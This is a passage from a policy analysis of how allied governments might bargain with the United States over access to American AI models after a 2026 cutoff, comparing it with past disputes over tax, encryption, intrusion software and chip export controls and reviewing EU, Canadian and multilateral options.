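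The allies had to take this threat seriously because the bill had already passed one chamber of Congress. But section 899 would have hurt the United States too. Wall Street worried that it would damage American assets, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Congress's tax estimators expected it to raise $116 billion over ten years. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, pointed out that significant revenue depended on other countries keeping the taxes it targeted. In that case, section 899 would have failed to change their policies.

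In late June the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding with the other G7 members and asked Republicans in Congress to drop section 899. The Republicans agreed, but warned that they would act immediately if the other members abandoned the deal or tried to "slow walk" it.

The G7 (2025) published the terms on 28 June, eleven days after its leaders left the Kananaskis summit. Groups with an American parent would be exempt from both the parent-country rule and the backstop. The members also promised to deal with any substantial unfair competition or profit shifting that resulted, and to simplify the tax. They called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding.

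This two-page statement changed no tax law. The members sent it to the Inclusive Framework, the wider group of countries that negotiates tax rules at the OECD. Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Looks to Revive 'Revenge Tax' if OECD Deal Falls Short* reports that the US Treasury wanted those countries to finish by the end of the year, and that its head of tax policy privately assured House Republicans that section 899 could return if they did not. The group published its agreement on 5 January 2026. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* records that 147 countries and jurisdictions had accepted it.

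In the example above, the country where the American group earned its profit can still collect the $10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it has no such tax, Britain can no longer collect the money instead. Any country that already taxes its companies' domestic and foreign profits at a minimum level can seek the same exemption, but in January only the United States qualified, according to KPMG's *European Commission publishes notice in support of Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package*.

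### How the tax deal became law

The minimum tax is a "common approach". No country has to adopt it, but any that does must apply it consistently with the agreed rules and accept the agreed exemptions, according to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). Countries review one another's laws, and a country that departs from the rules can lose its "qualified" status. Liechtenstein's government gave this as a central reason to adopt the new exemptions.

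The European Union could accommodate the deal under Article 32 of its minimum tax directive, which lets member states apply an international exemption once all of them have consented to it. Cyprus, the only member state outside the Inclusive Framework, gave the last consent needed, separately, on 8 January. Four days later the European Commission published a notice confirming that the exemptions applied. The EU therefore did not have to amend the directive, which Price (2026), in *The Pillar Two "Side-by-Side" Safe Harbour*, thought would be politically difficult.

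The shortcut may not survive a legal challenge. *The GloBE Side-by-Side System and Its Legal Implementation in the EU*, published in EC Tax Review, questions whether Article 32 can delegate so much to an outside body. Some countries also have to change their laws, and KPMG expected many to take until the second half of 2026 or 2027. Britain planned to backdate its legislation to 1 January 2026.

In *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*, the US Treasury called the agreement a "historic victory" for American sovereignty. Zorka Milin, a campaigner for corporate transparency, told the International Bar Association that it both "waters down and preserves" the global tax. The allies gave up revenue but kept a working system, and the United States gave up a tax it had never imposed. The countries have promised to review the effects by 2029,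 so the allies can reopen the subject, but with no assurance of recovering the revenue.

The G7 settled this dispute, but largely on the terms its most powerful member had proposed. An ally seeking notice before the next AI cutoff would be asking that same member to accept a limit on its own actions.

### Canada gives way alone

Canada was in a weaker position that weekend because it was bargaining over a tax of its own. Its digital services tax took 3 per cent of certain revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users, and the first payments were due on Monday 30 June 2025. On Friday, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Reuters' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with U.S* (2025) reported that Canada dropped it late on Sunday.

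The Canadian finance ministry published the G7's statement on the minimum tax the day before Canada announced that it would rescind its digital services tax. In the statement, members looked forward to "constructive dialogue" on taxing the digital economy. The Canadian government said in *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (Department of Finance Canada, 2025) that it had always preferred a multilateral agreement, but it gave up its own tax before one existed.

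In return, Canada got new talks with a target date of 21 July. That date passed without a deal, and on 1 August Trump raised tariffs on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement. Parliament still repealed the tax on 26 March 2026. The *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) backdates the repeal to 20 June 2024, the day the tax became law.

Acting as a group seems to have helped the allies get more in return. The G7 members secured the removal of section 899 and a written promise of a review, whereas Canada gave up its digital tax in return for a schedule of meetings. But Canada was far more exposed to American tariffs than most of the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the G7. The wider dispute over digital taxes remains open, and Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that countries have asked the OECD for a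 plan to continue work on the issue.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and strong encryption made that harder. American companies could generally sell mass-market products abroad only if the products used keys of 40 bits or less. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so guessing a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long as guessing a 40-bit one.

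Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued, arguing that source code is speech. He won in the trial court, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed its rules before the hearing.

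According to Hoefer, the debates after these lawsuits settled that export law can cover intangible code. In practice it does, since the Commerce Department still controls some encryption. But the courts never finally decided how far the First Amendment limits such controls. The Legion LegalTech case likewise ended without deciding the status of remote access.

Washington also tried to persuade other countries to support key recovery, under which a third party would keep a spare decryption key for the police. It took its case to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of weapons and sensitive technology to control. The group had 42 members at the end of 2017, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. It has a small secretariat in Vienna. Members decide by consensus, and each then licenses exports under its own law.

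In December 1998 the Wassenaar states removed controls on encryption of up to 56 bits, and on mass-market products of up to 64 bits. They agreed to control stronger mass-market software, which some of them had allowed companies to export freely. This was a partial success for Washington, but the Wassenaar states did not adopt key recovery. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign companies, which could still develop strong products. A majority of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the export limits.

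The Clinton administration gave way in January 2000 and allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Later that year the Wassenaar states removed their 64-bit limit for mass-market products.

This is the closest earlier case to what the allies want on AI, because the United States loosened a security control that it had defended for years. The allies probably helped by refusing to copy the American system in full, which made the control less effective and more costly for American business. The administration also faced a likely defeat in Congress and a possible one in court, so the allies did not force the change by themselves.

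### Wassenaar's control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states set out to restrict the trade in spyware, which companies were selling to repressive governments. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate "intrusion software", meaning programs that defeat a device's defences to take data or change how it runs. They also controlled the technology for developing such programs, but not the programs themselves. A Wassenaar Arrangement presentation, *Changes made to the lists 2012-2016*, explains that controlling the programs might have made any infected computer an export violation. A businesswoman flying from Paris to Tokyo with a virus on her laptop, for example, could have broken the law.

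The word "technology" caused much of the trouble, because the information a software company needs to repair a flaw, including how an attacker could exploit it, may also help someone develop intrusion software. Read literally, the control could have required a researcher in Lyon to get a licence before sending an American company a demonstration of a flaw in its own product. Just Security compared the problem to the earlier encryption debate and asked whether a clause aimed at weaponised code would also restrict knowledge about vulnerabilities.

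When the Commerce Department proposed an American version of the Wassenaar controls on surveillance tools in 2015, the security industry protested. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that the proposal had no licence exceptions for security research. Companies including Symantec and FireEye objected that its definition of controlled tools also covered legitimate products, such as programs that protect a computer by modifying how other software runs on it.

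The US government had accepted the control at Wassenaar, but it now told industry that it would not implement the control and would try to have it deleted, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*. The other members did not agree. American officials returned with a narrower request in 2017, supported by industry groups such as the software trade group BSA (2017).

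At a meeting in Vienna that December, chaired by France, the members exempted two activities from the technology controls: "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, and "cyber incident response", which means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) notes that Katie Moussouris, later a critic of the order against Anthropic, took part in the talks as a vulnerability expert.

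The correction came four years after the original decision, and the United States took longer to put it into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (October 2018) updated the American control list to reflect that meeting's agreements, but the bureau did not adopt the intrusion-software controls until 2021, when it included the exemptions for disclosure and incident response.

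These exemptions are relevant to AI, although they weren't written for it. Suppose Fable explains a flaw in hospital software, and a British researcher sends the explanation to the software's maker. If officials classed that explanation as technology for intrusion software, the exemption should cover the researcher's message. The exemption would not have kept Fable online in June 2026, because the order rested on separate powers. But it shows that governments can agree to exempt defenders while keeping a control on attackers.

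### Chipmaking equipment in 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. American equipment companies such as Applied Materials lost business, but ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still sell many of the machines that China wanted, so Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict those sales too.

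The United States could have tried to restrict Dutch and Japanese sales of chipmaking equipment to China through American law, which can cover a foreign machine if it contains American parts or relies on American technology. The Dutch and Japanese governments preferred to control their own companies' exports. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding in Washington but published no text. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export rules from July, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for certain advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, from September. Neither country's rules named China.

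The United States, Japan and the Netherlands negotiated their 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment outside the G7. Japan held the G7 presidency that year, but the Netherlands, which licenses ASML's exports, is not a member, and the controls could not have worked without it. The Wassenaar Arrangement was even less suitable because Russia is a member and could block a consensus.

Despite the arrangement, the United States acted alone again in October 2023, when it extended its export rules to some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese chip plants. Almost a year later, the Dutch government brought those machines under its own licensing system. By agreeing to coordinate, the Netherlands regained control of the licensing but had limited influence over how far the restrictions went.

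### The cases compared

| Dispute | Parties | Threat | Place of bargaining | Agreed text | What made it binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax, 2025–26 | United States and other G7 members | Section 899 | G7, then the OECD group | G7 statement, then OECD package | National and EU tax law, with peer review |
| Canada's digital tax, 2025–26 | United States and Canada | End of trade talks | Direct talks | No joint text | Canadian repeal law |
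| Encryption, 1990s | US government, developers and other exporting states | Court defeat, a bill in Congress and lost sales | United States and Wassenaar | Wassenaar limits of 1998 and US rule of 2000 | National export law |
| Intrusion software, 2013–21 | Wassenaar states and the security industry | US refusal to apply the control | Wassenaar | Exemptions of 2017 | National export law |
| Chip equipment, 2023 | United States, Japan and the Netherlands | Wider use of US export law | Three-way talks | Unpublished understanding | Japanese and Dutch export rules |

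In these disputes, allied governments acting alone never made the United States give up a power it wanted to keep. It used threats to win changes from others over tax and chip equipment. When it loosened its position on encryption and intrusion software, American companies and researchers were among those demanding the change.

### What the allies could threaten in 2026

Section 899 worked as a threat because Congress could have imposed it within weeks. The allies had no comparable threat at Evian. President Macron could only warn of lost sales, but customers had few alternatives to American models. In the 1990s, by contrast, American encryption companies already had foreign competitors, so they could show the government that its controls were reducing their sales.

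The United States could make the more immediate threat in 2026, because the Commerce Department could repeat its order at any time. That threat could persuade allies to accept security duties in return for access, much as the Netherlands accepted chip controls partly to keep its own licensing system, but it would not lead Washington to promise them notice.

A court ruling could put pressure on the US government, as Bernstein's victories did on the Clinton administration by suggesting that it might lose its licensing system altogether. Legion LegalTech's suit over Fable ended before any ruling, but another American customer could bring a case after the next cutoff, and a foreign government could support it with evidence of harm to its own hospitals or banks.

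### What each side could trade

The tax deal was easy to carry out because each side could see what it was getting. Congress deleted a clause from a bill, and the other countries wrote an exemption into rules they already had. A deal on AI models would be less clear-cut. The allies would accept security duties, and the United States would give notice of its decisions and the reasons for them.

American officials would give up more in a deal on access to AI models than they did in the tax deal. Section 899 was only a proposal, but the Commerce Department had already used its power to cut off foreign users and thought it might need to do so again.

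At Wassenaar, the United States failed to get the intrusion-software controls deleted but got two defensive activities exempted. This suggests a smaller bargain for the allies, who might have more chance of protecting named uses, such as repairing hospital software, than of limiting every future order. American security companies want the same protection, so the allies would have supporters in Washington.

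### Which body could write the rules

The G7's tax statement took effect because the Inclusive Framework already had detailed rules, a system of peer review and 147 participants. No such body exists for access to AI models. The Hiroshima process concerns developers' safety practices, and Wassenaar's lists set out which exports its members should control but do not require members to keep services open to one another. Wassenaar would also be a poor place to negotiate privileged access for Western allies because Russia is a member.

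A promise to give notice may not need a body of that size. The minimum tax required changes in many countries, while the United States could limit its own orders by amending the Commerce Department's regulations. Allied governments would need new rules only for the duties they accepted in return. The legal work would therefore be simpler than it was for the tax deal, but it would depend almost entirely on whether the United States was willing to do it.

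Even with that willingness, a negotiation would probably be too slow to end a sudden ban. The tax deal took about six months to go from the G7 statement to the OECD package, and the chip-equipment controls took about as long to become law in Japan and the Netherlands. The ban on Fable lasted 18 days. Governments would have to agree on the rules before the next emergency, while the allies' users still have access and Washington feels little pressure to bargain.

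## What allied governments can do outside the G7

Allied governments have more bargaining power with Washington when their users have alternatives. In June 2026 the foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had few close substitutes, so the US government could expect most of them to return when it lifted the ban. Allies can change that by building AI at home, finding other suppliers, making separate deals or taking the matter to another forum.

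### Why alternatives matter in bargaining

Suppose a Dutch insurer pays an American developer €10 million a year for a model, and a US ban cuts off its access. If the best alternative can do 40 per cent of the work, the insurer will probably wait for the ban to end. If it can do 90 per cent, the insurer may switch within weeks and never come back. The United States then loses a customer, and the ban does less to prevent attacks, because an attacker can get most of the model's abilities elsewhere.

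This only works for tasks that the alternative can do. A model that summarises claims as well as Fable does not help a power company that wants Mythos to search its control software for flaws. An administration that believes a model is dangerous may also accept losing the sales.

Allies also have some leverage because the United States needs their help. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea play crucial roles in the chip supply chain, and no export control on frontier AI will be credible without them. They could make their help conditional on notice before the next cutoff. But withholding it would weaken a policy that protects them too, and Washington showed in 2023 that it could extend its own law to some Dutch chipmaking machines.

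### The European Union's package

On 3 June, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the European Commission proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package. It consists of two draft laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with a strategy on open-source software and a plan for AI in energy. *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) says the package aims to reduce Europe's dependence on outside suppliers, which the Commission puts at more than 80 per cent of digital products, services and infrastructure.

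The sums are large, but most of them are targets for attracting investment, as Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out. The Commission hopes to raise:

- €120 billion for semiconductors;
- €200 billion for data centres by 2036;
- €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories", which are very large AI computing centres;
- €2 billion over seven years for open-source software.

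Public money would cover part of this and private investors would have to supply the rest.

The cloud law matters most for a dispute like the one in June. It would create four levels of assurance that a cloud service is free of foreign control, and public bodies would work out which level each of their activities needs. For the most critical public contracts, suppliers would have to use software and hardware made in the EU, and no country outside the EU could control the data or the service. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told The National (2026) that these contracts were "not a very big part" of the total and gave defence as an example.

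The law is still some way from taking effect. The draft report that the two members of the European Parliament in charge of it presented on 11 November is not the Parliament's final position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Once it has a final position, the Parliament has to agree on a text with the member states. One of the two members, Reinier van Lanschot, said the law is needed because Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and "someone else can switch it off", a concern the June order had raised for many Europeans.

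Even once enacted, the law would take years to change what Europeans can use. The aim is to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years, whereas the ban on Fable lasted 18 days. The new centres would also need foreign chips. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) notes that the EU makes less than 10 per cent of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips.

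More computing power in Europe does not by itself protect anyone from a cutoff. An American developer can still withdraw its model from a French hospital, even if the model runs in a data centre near Paris. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, makes this point in *Dependence Day?* (2026), but thinks that having the servers in France might help in negotiations. It wants governments to reserve part of Europe's public computing power for developing frontier models, and to use public contracts to create demand for them.

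Some governments are already replacing American software. France has begun moving its civil servants from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video service, the Associated Press reported, and its domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision. European substitutes exist for these products. According to the German Marshall Fund commentary, full technological sovereignty is unachievable, and European systems are likely to handle national security data while American ones serve business and industry.

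### Canada's coalition

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), published on 4 June, proposes combining resources with other democracies because Canada cannot match American or Chinese spending. It states that Canada's computing infrastructure should not depend on platforms that can be "restricted or withdrawn at the discretion of a foreign government". Eight days later, the United States restricted access to two AI models.

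Canada's AI strategy came with more than C$2.3 billion in new spending, according to CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). This includes C$700 million to subsidise computing for smaller companies, C$500 million for promising start-ups and C$500 million to help businesses adopt AI. The government is also negotiating with private partners that have proposed 850 megawatts of AI data centres by 2030. That is about 15 per cent of the 5,500 megawatts that Canadian businesses will need by then, according to an estimate the government cites.

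The international part of the plan is the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in Munich on 14 February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Members are meant to use common AI models, share computing infrastructure and agree on ways of evaluating models. The alliance has more substance than most such announcements because the Canadian developer Cohere is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha, which gives the two countries a company in common. In late October, Canada announced that it was buying a stake in Cohere.

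On 30 October Canada also joined EuroHPC, the European network of public supercomputers, as its 39th member country (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Canadian researchers and companies can now apply to use Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called shared computing an obvious step for middle powers but said it did not yet make them less dependent on the United States, which is building clusters of a gigawatt or more. UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*, which relays a Politico report, puts the cost of Europe's seven planned gigafactories at €30 billion.

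These projects will probably help first with ordinary business and government work. Cohere specialises in handling confidential data for companies and public bodies, so a ministry could use its models to search case files during an American cutoff. Replacing Mythos would take a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and neither the European nor the Canadian plan promises one by a particular date.

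### Open-weight and Chinese models

An ally that cannot wait for its own industry to develop models can download an open-weight one. A hospital, for example, could keep running the model on its own servers through a cutoff, even if the developer stopped publishing new versions.

Some of the best-known open-weight models come from China. The French AI and Digital Council notes that DeepSeek released one in January 2025 that nearly matched the leading models of the time. According to the German Marshall Fund commentary, the best Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon but can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does.

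If that is correct, Chinese models already give allies a fallback for much of the work they lost in June. They also weaken the American case for restricting a model of Fable's level, because the restriction does not apply to them. But few allied governments would want to run a power grid's defences on a Chinese model, even on their own computers, since a developer can train a model to have weaknesses that are hard to detect.

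European governments also depend on China for critical minerals. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Osmonbekov that losing those minerals would be "pretty catastrophic" for Europe, that losing AI models would be similar, and that Europeans feel they have to solve both problems. Switching from American to Chinese models would make Europe less dependent on the United States but more dependent on China.

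The supply of good open-weight models is not assured either. The French council thinks that Chinese laboratories almost certainly narrowed the gap with American models by distilling them, and Fable slowed down when it detected such attempts. If American developers get better at preventing distillation, Chinese models may fall further behind. The council also saw growing distrust within the US government of open-weight models, which could lead to limits on publishing American ones.

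### Separate deals

An ally can also ask Washington for its own exemption. Keir Starmer reportedly asked for one for Britain in June and was refused. If Clubic's unsourced report of the refusal is accurate, even one of the closest American allies could not get an exemption while the ban was in force.

Deals with developers have gone better. Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency Mythos 5 in September, after months of negotiation, and Britain's AI Security Institute regained early access to new models in October. Both are public bodies with a narrow purpose, so the risk of leaks is small and the benefit to American security is easy to explain. But the British institute had lost its access because the White House asked developers to withhold it, so such deals still depend heavily on the American government.

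The EU has begun to look for a more permanent arrangement. In July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that includes structured ways for Europeans to get secure access to advanced models. The EU and the US had also promised, in their trade framework agreed at Turnberry in Scotland, to seek an agreement to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules. The German Marshall Fund commentary suggests attaching a working group on frontier AI to that agreement, so that officials could settle disputes over export controls before they lead to bans.

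This would give European officials a regular meeting with the people who write the controls, which they lacked in June. But it would leave out Canada and Japan and put access to AI in the same negotiation as tariffs. The Trump administration could then offer access in return for concessions on trade or on the EU's rules for technology companies. In 2025, Canada dropped its digital tax in return for a schedule of talks, an example of how little a country may get when it bargains alone.

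### Other forums compared

None of the main international forums can order the Commerce Department to restore access. They differ in who can raise a complaint and in what their members could usefully agree on.

| Forum | Who belongs | What it can decide | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | Non-binding texts, by consensus | Attend if the host invites them |
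| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government testing bodies, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada | Common testing methods | Not members, but some let these bodies test their models |
| Pax Silica | The United States and partners, including Japan, Britain and the EU | Declarations and joint work on supply chains | Governments sign the declarations |
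| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Non-binding texts, by consensus | Attend if the host invites them |
| United Nations | 193 countries | Assembly recommendations, and binding Security Council decisions subject to veto | Can speak by invitation |
| US–China dialogue | The United States and China | Whatever the two governments agree | Talks between governments |

The International Network is the best place to deal with the technical side of a dispute. Its American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose risk evaluation the US government relied on in June. If the members had already agreed on how to test a model's safeguards, the British institute could have checked the American result within days. Other governments would then have known whether the danger was real, although the British finding would not have bound the Commerce Department.

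Pax Silica gives allies leverage because the United States wants its partners there to protect technology from theft and illicit transfer. In return, allies could ask for notice of cutoffs. But Canada, France, Germany and Italy did not sign the Pax Silica declaration in November, so they would have to join the bargaining late or rely on others.

The G20, which the United States chaired in 2026, would be a poor place to negotiate special access for American allies, because its members include China and Russia, which could block any text. It might be more useful for setting up a technical body. In October Canadian officials suggested a "technology stability board" for AI, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate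 on tech priorities* that such a body could be created through the G7 or the G20. The Financial Stability Board cannot force anyone to follow its standards, but national regulators often do, so an AI version could give governments a shared view of which models are dangerous.

Every affected country can speak at the United Nations. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council in September. The United States can veto any binding decision by the Council, so an ally that took a dispute there could gain sympathy without getting a remedy.

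The dialogue between the United States and China, which Washington announced in September together with a channel for AI incidents, excludes the allies. If the two countries agreed to restrict certain models, European and Japanese users would still be affected by an agreement their governments had no part in.

### Do sovereignty plans divide the allies?

Supporters say that a country with its own AI makes a better partner. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, calls the approach "sovereignty through partnership", meaning that countries pool research and business to reduce dependence (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026). A government that does not fear a cutoff has less reason to resent its supplier, and several medium-sized countries can together afford to build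 what none could build alone. Canada's entry into EuroHPC is one example. Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Israel and Turkey already belong to the network, so this European sovereignty project has been open to non-EU countries from the start.

Others see the plans as dividing the allies. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) described the American, European and Canadian announcements of early June as competing visions, each meant to strengthen its own side's economy. Governments that buy from their own companies take business from their partners' companies as well as from American ones. Each may also end up paying for a weaker version of what another ally is building.

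The European cloud law shows how both views could turn out to be right. Its strictest rules exclude control by any non-European country, including Canada, Britain and Japan. The companies and groups that have called the proposal discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The draft report would also extend the assessments to private operators in critical sectors, but only for activities that keep essential services running. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* discusses what this would mean for British suppliers.

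Cohere would be a test case for the EU law. The company is based in Toronto and will own Germany's best-known AI developer, and the Canadian government is becoming a shareholder. If the final law treats Cohere as a foreign supplier in critical work, Germany, Canada's closest European partner, could not use it where a cutoff would do the most harm. If the law admits companies from countries that offer similar access in return, it could become the basis of a shared market. The text that the Parliament and member states negotiate will therefore matter more than the declarations of partnership.

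A strict European law could also put the allies' bargaining with Washington at risk. American companies would lose sales, which might persuade the administration to offer more reliable access, but the administration might equally threaten tariffs, as it did over digital taxes. *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls the Sovereign Technology Alliance the strategy's most promising geopolitical idea but finds that the government gave too little thought to how great-power rivalry would affect the alliance.

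### Who the G7 leaves out

The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's people. China, the other leading AI power, is not a member, and India attends only when the host invites it. India's prime minister was able to object at Evian to the June order because Macron had invited him. A hospital in Jakarta or Lagos lost access to Fable on the same night as one in Lyon, but the Indonesian and Nigerian governments were not at the summit.

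The G7's small membership matters more for some agreements than for others. Its members need nobody else's consent to promise to warn one another before cutting off a model, and a small group is more likely to agree. But if the G7 set common standards for testing, and the American government used them to decide which countries could receive a model, seven rich countries would in effect have set the terms for everyone. India and other large users would have good reason to reject standards they had no part in writing.

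Because China is not in the G7, members can discuss sharing defensive tools without a rival present. But Chinese laboratories publish some of the models that people turn to when American ones are unavailable, and a G7 standard would not apply to those laboratories. Macron reportedly considered inviting Xi Jinping to Evian but settled for a call before the summit. It would be easier to involve China in technical talks on testing than in a leaders' meeting about who may use American models.

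### The American presidency in 2027

The G7 presidency passes on 1 January 2027 from France to the United States, which was a party to the dispute. Under the French presidency, the allies could object to the order within days at the AI lunch. An American host could leave such a session off the programme or invite only executives who support its policy.

The Trump administration's actions in 2026 are the best available guide to its AI agenda. According to Scott, Trump chose voluntary cooperation with developers over mandatory rules in the executive order of 2 June, to keep the United States dominant in AI. At Evian, the administration accepted language against technology leakage. An American agenda along these lines would favour security duties for partners and an American-led standards forum, and would leave little room for limits on export controls.

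The allies would still have a veto over G7 texts, which could matter more in 2027 than it did in 2026 because the United States will be the host and is likely to want agreements to announce. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both asked for an American-led standards body, which would have little influence abroad if the other six members refused to join. Those six could join on the condition that they receive notice of access restrictions and the reasons for them. Their membership would give them more bargaining power than the complaints they brought to Evian, provided that Washington wants the body enough to accept that condition.

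The other six G7 members can continue working together without the United States. Macron's proposed platform for common standards and Canada's alliance with Germany do not depend on the G7 presidency, though neither can restore access to an American model. The United Kingdom will be the next ally to set the G7's agenda, in 2028.
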